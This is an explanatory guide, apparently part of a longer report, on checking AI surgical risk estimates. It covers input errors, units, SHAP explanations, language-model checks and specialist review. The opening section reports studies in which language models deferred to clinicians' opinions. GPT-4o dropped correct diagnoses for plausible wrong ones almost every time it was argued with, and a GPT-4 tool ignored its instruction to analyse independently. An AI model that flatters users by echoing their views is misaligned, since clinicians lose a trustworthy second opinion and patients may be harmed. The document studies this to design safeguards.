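*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study used eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first gave possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the opinion came from an expert and included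 the correct diagnosis, while in another it was plausible but omitted the correct diagnosis.

After seeing the expert's opinion, the models agreed with the clinician much more often. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but some of that gain was copying, since the expert had already named it. After the misleading opinion, they listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, and Gemini 3 Pro had no drop at its high reasoning setting.

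When the researchers then argued with the models, GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one every time, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. A clinician could therefore learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on usually kept its diagnosis, accepting a correct argument about 27% of the time and a wrong one about 6% of the time.

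When the clinician's opinion was prefaced with a statement that the clinician was unsure of it, the three models tested this way mostly recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading opinions, and they kept the benefit of good ones. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs also removed many harmful suggestions, but after this filter GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions. Averaging 20 risk estimates would similarly help little if the clinician's number had shifted all 20 in the same direction.

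The experiment concerned diagnosis, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested, so its percentages don't apply directly to surgical risk. Numerical estimates probably still have the same weakness. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models shifted their numerical estimates towards a number they had been shown. Models with low confidence were susceptible even when their original answers were accurate.

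Telling the model to ignore the clinician's opinion may not work. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted the AI from the start, while others answered first and then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't.

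The trial is also evidence against having clinicians always go first. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. Clinicians may have gained by relying on the AI early, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Also, the clinicians who answered first got a second opinion from the AI that their own answers had already influenced.

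There is still a case for an independent estimate in surgery despite these results. The trial's clinicians and AI worked from the same written case, but an anaesthetist can also watch the patient walk into the room. The hospital also can't audit a judgement that nobody recorded. To keep the two estimates independent, the hospital can run the language model on the record before the anaesthetist files a note, or first remove any notes that contain a risk opinion, and hide the result from the anaesthetist. Once she has locked in her own figure, the software shows both. She can then discuss the case with the model, but the hospital should keep the model's original estimate as its independent one.

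## Checking the model's estimate for one patient

Before an AI risk estimate affects care, a clinician should confirm that the software produced it for the right patient, from correct data and for the outcome that matters to the decision. This check takes a few minutes for a model with a dozen or so visible inputs. The clinician should do the check after locking in an independent estimate. It helps if the software lists the inputs before it shows the result, because someone who already thinks the result is too high may stop checking after finding one error that raised it.

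### Seven checks

1. The name, date of birth and planned operation are right.
2. The patient, the operation and its urgency fall within the model's intended use.
3. The inputs are correct, current and in the units the model expects.
4. The clinician knows which inputs are missing and what the software used instead.
5. The outcome and time span match the decision.
6. The estimate is plausible given how often the outcome follows this operation.
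7. The model's inputs include every important fact about the patient.

Plans change between referral and surgery, so the operation needs confirming even when the name is right. A change of urgency can also take a patient outside the model's intended use. If the 78-year-old woman's tumour blocks her bowel next week, an estimate from a model for planned surgery will no longer apply to her.

A tool may be suitable for predicting only some outcomes. *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* tested the calculator on 198 emergency operations for colorectal cancer. The calculator ranked patients well by their risk of death, and the total number of deaths was close to the prediction. But it predicted too few cases of several complications and ranked patients poorly by their risk of wound infection. A team with similar results could use the figure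 for death and disregard the one for wound infection. The hospital's local validation should reveal such problems, which is important because most machine-learning models in surgery come from a single centre, as Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*.

The fifth check requires the outcome's definition, not just its name. Yang and colleagues found three definitions of "operative mortality" in nine studies. Four studies counted only deaths within 30 days, two added later deaths caused by surgical complications, and three added later deaths during the same hospital stay. In *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025) counted patients at a hospital in Taiwan as dead if they left in a critical condition against medical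 advice and did not return within 30 days. They counted as survivors other patients who went home alive and did not return, so the data could miss deaths at home.

### A worked example with a wrong blood result

The following model is invented and nobody should use it for patients. It estimates the risk of death within 30 days of planned bowel surgery from three facts:

log-odds = −4.00 + 0.05 × (age − 70) + 0.02 × (130 − haemoglobin) + 0.01 × (creatinine − 80)

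Haemoglobin is in g/L and is low in anaemia. Creatinine is in µmol/L and rises when the kidneys work poorly. Real models use similar tests. For example, *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* describes a logistic model that predicts death after hip fracture surgery from ten inputs, including creatinine and haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells).

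The woman is 78 and her creatinine is 98. Her GP's referral, now eight weeks old, gave her haemoglobin as 86, and the software used that value:

−4.00 + 0.40 + 0.88 + 0.18 = −2.54, which is a risk of 7.3%

Since then she has had an iron infusion, and last week her haemoglobin was 118. With the new result the calculation becomes:

−4.00 + 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.18 = −3.18, which is a risk of 4.0%

The hospital sends patients with a risk of 5% or above to the consultant-led clinic. Her estimated risk is above this threshold with the old result and below it with the current one.

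Wrong units can have a larger effect. Some laboratories report haemoglobin in g/dL, which makes the number ten times smaller, and creatinine in mg/dL, which makes it about 88 times smaller.

| Error | Haemoglobin used | Creatinine used | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 98 | 4.0% |
| Old haemoglobin | 86 | 98 | 7.3% |
| Haemoglobin in g/dL | 11.8 | 98 | 26% |
| Creatinine in mg/dL | 118 | 1.11 | 1.6% |
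| Old haemoglobin and creatinine in mg/dL | 86 | 1.11 | 2.9% |

Someone will probably question the 26% estimate, but the 1.6% is more dangerous because it looks reassuring. In the last row, the two errors partly cancel, so a clinician who corrected only the old haemoglobin would move the estimate from 2.9% to 1.6%, further from the right answer. It is therefore best to check every input before rerunning the model.

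Software can also hide an error by treating an impossible value as missing and filling the gap. The conventional machine-learning models that Chen and colleagues built for comparison replaced such values with the dataset's median. These models accepted only weights from 25 to 200 kg, so for a patient who weighed 210 kg, the calculation would have used the median of 65 kg.

If the invented model replaced a missing haemoglobin with an average of 130, the woman's estimate would be 3.2%, whether her true value was 118 or 86. The clinician can test how much a missing value matters by running the model with a plausible low value and a plausible high one. Here a haemoglobin of 90 gives 6.8% and 130 gives 3.2%. These estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, so she needs the blood test. If both were on the same side, the referral decision could go ahead without it.

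### The base rate and facts outside the model

In this hospital, 2% of patients die within 30 days of planned bowel cancer surgery. An estimate of 4% is twice that average, which her age, mild anaemia and creatinine can explain. A hospital might ask clinicians to recheck the inputs whenever an estimate is more than five times the base rate or less than a fifth of it. That rule would catch the 26% estimate but not the 1.6% estimate, so it can't replace the initial check of the inputs.

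The last check is for facts the model doesn't use, such as a chest infection this week or a tumour that has started to bleed. Models often leave out frailty and function too, which anaesthetists and geriatricians assess in more detail. The invented model doesn't use the woman's two falls or her loss of strength. The clinician should write such facts down before deciding how much they change the risk, because another input may already reflect some of them.

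### What a feature explanation shows

Many models display an explanation beside the estimate, usually a bar chart of SHAP values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP splits one prediction into a baseline, which is the model's average prediction, and a contribution from each input. The baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction.

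For example, suppose the invented model's average patient is 70, with a haemoglobin of 130 and a creatinine of 80. The baseline is then −4.00 on the log-odds scale, and the SHAP values are the terms in the sum above. With the old blood result, they are +0.40 for age, +0.88 for haemoglobin and +0.18 for creatinine. Haemoglobin has the longest bar, so the clinician should check the date of that test first. If creatinine were in the wrong units, its bar would be −0.79, and a careful reader might notice that a negative value is odd for a woman whose creatinine is slightly raised.

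The chart is less useful for spotting missing information. A missing haemoglobin value filled in with the average contributes exactly zero, so it has no bar. Facts that the model doesn't use as inputs, such as her falls, don't appear either.

SHAP values also don't measure causal effects. The +0.88 describes how the formula uses haemoglobin. It doesn't show that anaemia itself adds that much risk, because anaemia is also a sign of bleeding tumours and long illness, which iron does not cure. The same problem affects the corrected estimate, because most patients with a haemoglobin of 118 in a real model's training data would not have had a recent infusion. So 4.0% is the correct output for her current blood result, but her true risk may not have fallen that far from 7.3%.

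The invented model is additive, meaning that each input has a separate effect on the log-odds. In additive models, an input's SHAP value depends only on that input and shows exactly how the prediction changes with it. Random forests and gradient boosting models are usually not additive. Günther and colleagues describe a heart disease model in which older patients tended to have higher SHAP values for age. For one patient, though, the predicted risk would have been lower at an older age, because the contributions of other inputs can also change with age. A doctor who inferred from the general pattern that a given patient's predicted risk would rise with age could therefore be wrong. The researchers also show patients of nearly the same age whose SHAP values for age had opposite signs.

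One proposal is for the software to show how much the prediction actually changes when one input changes, for the patient and for 50 similar people, and to warn the clinician if the results vary widely. Without such a display, the clinician can change one input and rerun the model to see how much the prediction changes, which is what most people want to know when they look at the bars.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

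The best evidence on checking a model's estimate for one patient is indirect, because it comes mostly from studies of diagnosis. In one surgical example, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP charts favourably, but nobody tested whether the charts helped them find a wrong prediction.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed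 the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Studies of medical imaging show a similar gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two of these had good results, two bad, one mixed, and one found no effect. In one of the studies with bad results, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time in a test that included deliberately misclassified cases.

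Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. The participants reviewed risk scores calculated from a table of facts, much as a clinician checking a surgical risk estimate would, but they were not clinicians.

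However, some studies have found that explanations help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted the areas behind its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes another in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and see whether there is a lesion, but an anaesthetist looking at a long bar for haemoglobin can check only the blood result, not whether +0.88 is the right weight.

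The design of the explanation seems to matter. In the imaging review, one of the two studies with good safety results presented evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases, rather than only showing which features drove the answer. A surgical version might list the strongest reasons why the woman's risk could be higher than 4% and why it could be lower. Until someone tests that in surgery, clinicians should use explanations to decide which inputs to check first, not as a reason to believe the estimate.

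### Extra checks for language models

Language models need the same seven checks and several more, because they work from free text and their output can include facts that aren't in it.

The results so far are promising but depend heavily on the set-up. Chen and colleagues gave the small language model Llama 3.1-8B surgical patients' notes, passages from an anaesthesia textbook and a few example cases. They tested it on 4,899 patients, 96 of whom counted as deaths under the study's definition. XGBoost, in the table below, is a form of gradient boosting.

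| Method | Deaths flagged (of 96) | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with textbook and examples | 90 | about 290 | 31% |
| Same language model without either | 54 | about 2,390 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | 82 | about 510 | 16% |
| XGBoost | 35 | 61 | 57% |

With the full set-up, the language model flagged more of the deaths than logistic regression and raised fewer false alarms. Its AUROC of 0.957 was comparable to XGBoost's, so part of its advantage over XGBoost in the table comes from flagging patients more readily. Without the textbook and examples, the same model flagged nearly half of all patients and was nearly useless. A hospital that edits the prompt should therefore test the model again, as it would a new one.

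The notes in this study included fields for discharge diagnosis and treatment, and the model relied partly on the diagnosis field. Chen and colleagues say the notes were written before the operation. A hospital repeating the test should check the notes' dates, because a note written afterwards could reveal the outcome.

*LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for lung cancer surgery whose estimates surgeons can change. A language model writes remarks about the patient's risks, and a second model combines them with clinical facts and measurements from scans to produce the estimate. If the surgeon edits the remarks, the estimate changes immediately. The surgeon can easily add a missing fact this way, but the new estimate is no longer independent of the surgeon, so the software should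 keep the original. The estimate covers any of ten complications, so the team can't tell from a high estimate which one to prepare for. Complications occurred in 22.6% of the training patients and 53.5% of the test patients, which is a good reason to check calibration locally before reading the output as a percentage.

The first extra check is to trace the facts. The software should list each fact behind the estimate, with the note and date it came from, and the clinician should open the source for those that matter most. Errors to look for include:

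- a diagnosis that appears in no note
- "no history of heart failure" turned into heart failure
- a relative's illness recorded as the patient's
- an old problem copied forward as if it were current

Such errors are common enough to justify the time spent checking. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* cites an analysis of 200 AI-drafted clinical notes in which clinicians frequently corrected factual details. Omissions are harder to spot, so the clinician should also compare the list with her own summary of the patient's problems.

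The second check is to run the model several times. Language models' outputs vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt, according to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers appendicitis in children. If five runs give 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 9%, the clinician should find out what was different about the 9% run before using the middle value. Five identical answers show that the model is consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistake.

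The clinician or the model's owner can also change one fact about the patient and see whether the estimate moves in a sensible direction. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* used this test outside surgery, on invented patients with the same clinical data but different brain scans. GPT-5 gave the patient with the larger bleed a higher risk. The test can expose a model that ignores an important fact, but it can't show that the size of the change is right.

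A safer design has the language model extract facts and a conventional model calculate the risk. This makes review easier because a clinician can check an extracted fact such as "liver metastases: yes" against a scan report in seconds, whereas no document in the record can confirm a risk of 8%. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* used language models to find other illnesses, sites of cancer spread and descriptions of physical condition in notes written before treatment. Adding these facts to a colon cancer survival model raised its C-index, a measure of ranking similar to the AUROC, from 0.59 with cancer stage alone to 0.70. The study predicted overall survival, not surgical risk.

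### What to do with the result

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| All checks pass and the estimate is close to the clinician's own | Accept the estimate for the decision it was meant for |
| The patient, operation, a value or a unit is wrong | Correct the source record, rerun the model and repeat the checks |
| An input is missing | Get the result, or go ahead if low and high values give the same decision |
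| The patient, operation or outcome is outside the intended use | Set the estimate aside as out of scope and use a suitable tool or clinical judgement |
| A language model's estimate relies on a fact with no source | Remove the fact and rerun, or set the estimate aside if the fact returns |
| Repeated runs fall on both sides of the threshold with no clear reason | Send the patient for fuller review |
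| The inputs are right, but an important fact is missing from the model or the clinician's estimate is very different | Send the patient for fuller review |

Correcting an input is not an override, because the clinician is still using the model's estimate. She should correct a value only to match the facts, never to get a preferred result. She should also report the fault to the model's owner, since the same wrong unit may affect every patient whose blood that laboratory tested. If she sets an estimate aside as out of scope, she should label it that way in the record so that nobody later copies it into a letter.

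The hospital should define "very different" in advance, for example as two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the threshold, or one that is at least double the other. Clinicians should follow this rule even when they are confident. In the data from Kotzé and colleagues, among patients the anaesthetist considered lower-risk, those with a higher-risk model estimate died about ten times as often as those with a lower-risk one.

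The woman with the bowel tumour meets both conditions. Her corrected estimate is 4%, the anaesthetist's is 8%, and the model has no information about her falls, so her case goes to fuller review. If an emergency left no time for this review, the team could plan her monitoring around the higher figure, but it should not refuse her an operation because the disagreement is unresolved.

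## Review by anaesthetists and geriatricians

Fuller review of an AI risk estimate usually starts with an anaesthetist, and a geriatrician should also see the patient if she is old and frail. A record-based model uses only existing records, while these specialists can watch her climb stairs, test her memory and ask what she wants from the operation. Their assessment adds the most information for people who rarely see a doctor. According to *The Relationship Between Frailty and Clinical and Patient-Reported Outcomes*, one American health system considered an automated frailty index but chose a bedside questionnaire, partly because the index could not score patients with no earlier records.

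### What the anaesthetist adds

The anaesthetist talks to the patient, examines her and gives her an ASA class. Class I is for healthy patients, class II for those with mild illness, class III for those with severe illness, and class IV for those whose illness constantly threatens their life. Class V is for patients who will probably die without the operation, and class VI is for brain-dead organ donors. In planned surgery, the boundary between classes II and III matters most, and anaesthetists often disagree about which of the two a patient belongs in.

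Language models can assign the class fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* describes a study of 2,851 patients in which ChatGPT-4's agreement with anaesthetists had a kappa of 0.858, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In a study of 203 children, the kappa was 0.72. A hospital could use such a tool to fill in missing classes, but it shouldn't treat the result as a second opinion, because the model can't take into account anything that nobody has written down, such as the patient getting breathless while dressing.

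Functional capacity is how much physical work a patient can do. Anaesthetists measure it in metabolic equivalents (METs). Sitting still uses one MET, and climbing two flights of stairs takes about four. Health records seldom contain this information, so it is one of the most useful things an anaesthetist can add, but a general impression is a poor guide to it. In the METS study, published in *The Lancet* in 2018, about 1,400 patients took an exercise test before major surgery. Using their judgement, anaesthetists identified only 19% of the patients who could not reach four METs. The Duke Activity Status Index, a 12-question form about everyday activities, helped predict death or heart attack within 30 days, while the anaesthetists' judgement did not. An anaesthetist who wants to override a model because a patient "seems fit" should use the form first.

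Formal exercise testing is more exact. The patient pedals a stationary bicycle against increasing resistance while a mask measures the oxygen she uses and the carbon dioxide she breathes out. The main results are her peak oxygen uptake and her anaerobic threshold, the level of effort at which her muscles need more energy than her oxygen supply can support. In the METS study, peak oxygen uptake was related to complications but did not help to predict death or heart attack within 30 days. The test also needs equipment and trained staff, and some people with bad hips or knees can't do it. It is most useful when the result could change the decision, such as whether to perform a major resection or a smaller procedure.

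Airway assessment has little to do with most risk estimates. The anaesthetist checks how far the patient can open their mouth and bend their neck, looks at their teeth, and asks about problems with earlier anaesthetics. Deaths from airway problems are so rare that they have almost no effect on a model of 30-day mortality. A patient whose neck is stiffened by arthritis still needs an experienced anaesthetist with the right equipment, even if their estimated risk is only 0.5%.

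The anaesthetist also looks for undiagnosed heart disease. A murmur in someone who has fainted could mean a narrowed aortic valve, which a heart scan can confirm. Until that diagnosis is recorded, a model that relies on recorded diagnoses will estimate the patient's risk as if their heart were normal. Software may eventually find some of these patients. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced ECG score for perioperative risk assessment in non-cardiac surgery* (2026) tests whether an AI-read ECG can predict death within 30 days, using the records of 46,135 adults at one hospital.

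### Thresholds for senior and critical care

The reviewed estimate helps to decide who looks after the patient and where she goes afterwards. In England and Wales, the clearest rule is for emergency bowel surgery. National audit standards count a predicted risk of death of 5% or more as high, and expect a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist in theatre and a critical care bed afterwards. Planned surgery has no equally settled figure, so hospitals set their own. One with a 5% threshold might adopt this policy:

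| Reviewed risk of death within 30 days | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Nurse assessment | Ordinary ward |
| 1–4.9% | Nurse assessment, with referral if anything is worrying | Ordinary ward or enhanced care |
| 5–9.9% | Consultant anaesthetist's clinic | Critical care bed booked |
| 10% or more | Consultant's clinic and a joint meeting before anyone sets a date | Critical care bed booked |

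Enhanced care means closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides, but without support for failing organs.

The thresholds should be minimums, because some patients with a low risk of death need a monitored bed for another reason, such as severe sleep apnoea in someone who will need strong painkillers. When an anaesthetist books a bed for such a reason, the record should make clear that they aren't disputing the estimated risk of death.

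Some models predict the need for intensive care separately. This helps, but these models learn from where past patients were sent, which depended partly on how many beds were free. If a hospital used to send frail patients to ordinary wards because intensive care was full, a model built on its records may give similar patients a low estimate.

### What the geriatrician adds

The geriatrician's main contribution is the comprehensive geriatric assessment, which includes the patient's medicines, nutrition and risk of falls. *Comprehensive Peri-Operative Risk Assessment and Management of Geriatric Patients* notes that there is no established gold-standard tool for it and that a full assessment needs a lot of time and specialised staff. Hospitals therefore usually screen for frailty first.

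The Risk Analysis Index, a common frailty screening tool in the US, has 14 questions about health and daily functioning and takes about 30 seconds. Scores range from 0 to 81. *Agreement Between Provider-Completed and Patient-Completed Preoperative Frailty Screening* defines frailty as a score of 37 or above, while the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used 42 for its alerts. A patient who scores 39 would be frail under only the first of these rules, so a referral letter should give the score as well as the label. British hospitals often use the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). A score of 5 means the person needs help with things like shopping, money or heavy housework.

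Software can also estimate frailty from records. *External validation of an AI-based preoperative frailty index using real-world data* (2025) tested one such index on 152,364 surgical patients aged 65 or over. An index like this could help a hospital find people to assess, but a high score doesn't show whether a patient is weak because she eats too little, because her medicines make her dizzy or because she has Parkinson's disease. A geriatrician can find the cause, and some of these causes are treatable.

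The assessment is worth doing even before a small operation. *Association of Preoperative Frailty and Operative Stress With Mortality* describes earlier results in which frail US veterans had high death rates even after operations that put little stress on the body. Another study, summarised in HealthDay's *Preoperative Frailty Tied to Postoperative Outcomes in Older Adults*, found that outcomes varied much more with the patient's frailty than with the stress of the operation.

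Doctors often miss memory problems until somebody tests for them. In a London trial of 176 patients having vascular surgery, those who had a geriatric assessment received significantly more new diagnoses, including cognitive impairment, chronic kidney disease and chronic lung disease. They probably already had these illnesses, but a model using their records from before the assessment would not have counted them. *Perioperative Best Practices and Delirium in Patients With Cognitive Impairment* describes how researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used software that reads clinical notes to identify surgical patients with cognitive impairment. The software can identify these patients only if someone has recorded a hint of the impairment in their notes.

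Geriatricians also ask who does the patient's shopping, whether she can wash and dress without help, and what has changed over the past six months. They check which tablets she takes, since a prescription list can be out of date. A model may treat a long list of medicines as a sign of illness, but a geriatrician can stop a sleeping tablet or bladder medicine that makes delirium (sudden confusion) more likely after surgery.

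Finally, the geriatrician asks which outcomes the patient would accept. Many risk models can't help with this because their data don't show where patients lived after surgery. U.S. Medicine reports that the US veterans' surgical database covered only the first 30 days after surgery until researchers linked it to a file of patients' places of residence. In a longer follow-up of older Americans living in the community, 27.8% of frail patients died within a year of major surgery, compared with 6.0% of those who were not frail.

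### Evidence on geriatric assessment and frailty review

Several trials and large cohorts have studied specialist assessment before surgery. They are only indirect evidence that a specialist's review of an AI risk estimate improves care, because they did not test such reviews.

The strongest result is for delirium. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of comprehensive geriatric assessment on postoperative outcomes in elderly surgery*, pooled seven reports of randomised trials with 1,325 patients. Two of the reports appear to come from the same Dutch trial, so the true number is probably nearer 1,100.

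| Outcome | Geriatric assessment | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 28.5% | 37.0% | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) |
| Readmission | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.26 (0.86–1.84) |

If assessment does reduce delirium, about 12 patients need to be assessed to prevent one case. The review was meant to cover planned surgery, but more than half of the patients in the delirium comparison had a broken hip, which is an emergency. A statistical test also suggested that trials that found no benefit might be missing from the literature.

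There was no clear effect on length of stay or everyday functioning. The trial closest to the case of the 78-year-old woman with a bowel tumour included 114 Norwegian patients with colorectal cancer and found no significant difference in reoperations or three-month survival. In the Dutch trial, which covered surgery for solid tumours, patients who had usual care were more likely to return to their previous living situation (odds ratio 1.84, confidence interval 1.01 to 3.37). That difference may be due to chance, but a hospital still shouldn't promise patients that a geriatric assessment will keep them independent.

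Studies of frailty screening are much larger but mostly not randomised. Surgeons at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center recorded the Risk Analysis Index before planned operations, and from February 2018 they could not close a frail patient's visit in the software until they had responded to an alert. If they thought surgery might help the patient, they had to record a discussion about frailty or make a referral to the patient's primary care doctor or a preoperative clinic. The study compared 22,722 patients from before the change with 27,741 from after it. Deaths within a year fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, which could be due to chance.

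The alert probably doesn't explain most of that fall. Among frail patients, 16.0% died within a year if the surgeon took at least one of the recommended steps, compared with 20.2% if the surgeon took none. The surgeons chose which patients to refer, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even if the steps caused the whole difference, they would have prevented about 25 deaths among the 590 patients who received them. The overall fall amounts to about 150 fewer deaths, so most of it must have another cause, such as general improvements in care.

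The Pittsburgh programme grew out of work at the city's veterans' hospital, which developed the "Surgical Pause". Staff use the Risk Analysis Index to pick out the frailest 5–10% of surgical patients for further evaluation before the operation (American College of Surgeons, 2024). The first evaluation covered 9,153 patients treated between 2007 and 2014 (HealthDay, 2016). Deaths within 30 days fell after screening began in 2011, and frail patients' adjusted odds of being alive after 180 days were almost three times as high as before. Surgery and patient selection can change over seven years, so a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't show how much of the improvement was due to screening. A press release by the US veterans' department (VA, 2024) nevertheless calls the Surgical Pause "proven to decrease mortality" and says that all VA surgical sites are adopting it.

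*Frailty Screening and Multidisciplinary “Surgical Pause” Can Define Who Proceeds to Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) summarises results from another veterans' hospital, where a joint committee reviewed 388 frail patients between 2011 and 2023. The committee could let the operation go ahead, delay it for medical treatment, change it to something less invasive, or recommend no surgery. About a third of patients in the first two groups died within a year, compared with just over half in the other two. DuCoin counts the similar one-year survival in the first two groups in favour of treatment before surgery. However, the committee chose each patient's path, and the patients it steered away from surgery were frailer. The figures show that the committee could recognise which patients were likely to die, but they don't show that its decisions helped patients live longer.

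A large randomised trial should provide better evidence on joint review than any of the studies above, though it doesn't use an AI estimate either. *THE PAUSE TRIAL* (Arya, 2024) describes its design. At three veterans' hospitals, groups of surgical specialties switched in random order from usual care to frailty screening, with referral to a board that includes surgeons, anaesthetists, geriatricians and palliative care staff. BiotechHunter's *PAtient-centered mUltidiSciplinary Care for vEterans Undergoing Surgery (PAUSE)* lists 35,015 participants and a completion date of September 2026.

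Assessment can help only if it leads to an effective treatment, and exercise before surgery is less reliable than many hospitals assume. BJS Academy's *Home-based prehabilitation for older surgical patients with frailty* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 847 frail older adults in which home-based prehabilitation did not reduce disability or complications. Patients who completed more than 75% of the exercises had less disability, but they may have been fitter or better supported to begin with. McIsaac (2026), in *Home-Based Prehabilitation for Older Surgical Patients With Frailty*, names competing priorities and motivation as the main reasons people didn't keep to the programme. A geriatrician who prescribes exercises should therefore ask who will help the patient do them.

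### Two ways of organising review

A hospital can show the estimate to everyone who assesses patients, or send it to a few trained people who decide how to act on it. Singapore General Hospital chose the first approach with CARES-ML, a machine-learning model that predicts death within 30 days and an intensive care stay of more than 24 hours. It has used the model for all operations since June 2023. The inputs include medical history, ASA class and test results, according to the hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023).

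*AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, 2023) describes the intended process. An anaesthetist and a surgeon see the patient about ten days before the operation. Low-risk patients can normally go ahead, while for the three higher-risk groups the team looks for problems it can treat, such as anaemia. For the highest-risk patients, the team may consider a less invasive operation or no surgery, or postpone the operation if there is no intensive care bed. Just before surgery, staff add the latest results, and doctors can then raise or lower the score.

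Interviews with staff suggest that it worked less well in practice. Thai (2026) reports on interviews between February and August 2025 with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used CARES-ML at the hospital's pre-admission centre. They thought it promising for ambiguous cases but of little extra value in routine ones. They were often unsure what to do with a result, and the generic output added little to what they already thought, so using the model became a procedure to complete. They also found the model's inputs unclear, although the hospital had announced the general types of input in 2023.

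Interviewees also described unclear roles and a professional hierarchy that weakened their sense of responsibility for the result. A nurse might see a high estimate and assume the anaesthetist will deal with it, while the anaesthetist assumes the nurse would have mentioned anything important. Inconsistent training and a fragmented interface added to the work. The interviews can't show how common these problems were or whether they harmed patients. The hospital planned a 9,000-patient randomised trial to measure the model's effect on outcomes.

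Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston took the second approach with its FLEX score. This machine-learning model predicts death and readmission within 30 days, length of stay and discharge to somewhere other than home. It also lists the diagnoses and past operations that contributed most to each patient's risk. Its developers built and tested it on the records of 243,479 patients at four hospitals.

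The hospital runs the model on operations scheduled for the next 30 days. A research assistant starts with the highest-risk patients and works down to a threshold agreed with the surgeons. For each patient, the assistant reads the notes for things the model may not fully capture, such as frailty or difficult home circumstances, and writes a short summary. One surgeon then decides whether to refer the patient to a clinic where geriatricians, anaesthetists, surgeons, physiotherapists and nutrition staff assess patients together. The other surgeons don't have to use the model.

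The process began with four colorectal surgeons and expanded after two months to a department of more than 30. Between May and August 2025, the same two people screened over 2,200 scheduled operations, narrowing a weekly list of more than 100 patients to about ten.

*Precision perioperative AI* argues that a preoperative model needs good calibration, reproducible results and a link to a clinical pathway before it can improve care. Boston has that link, because the surgeon makes a yes-or-no decision about a named clinic. Singapore's staff said they needed clearer directives. The Boston method is probably better for a hospital that is starting out, mainly because training two people well is much easier than training two hundred.

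The Boston hospital has reported how many patients it screened but not whether they did better. The process also depends heavily on one surgeon, who needs a deputy. The assistant and the surgeon see the model's ranking first, so neither makes an independent estimate. About nine in ten patients fall below the cut-off, and the team won't notice if the model wrongly gives one of them a low risk. A hospital that copies the method could have the team review a few randomly chosen patients below the cut-off every week, and let nurses and anaesthetists refer anyone who worries them.

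### A patient with a modest risk of death

Under the policy above, the 78-year-old woman would have a nurse assessment and probably go to an ordinary ward if only the model's 4% risk estimate were used. She gets a fuller review because the anaesthetist estimated her risk at 8%. The clinical details that follow are invented.

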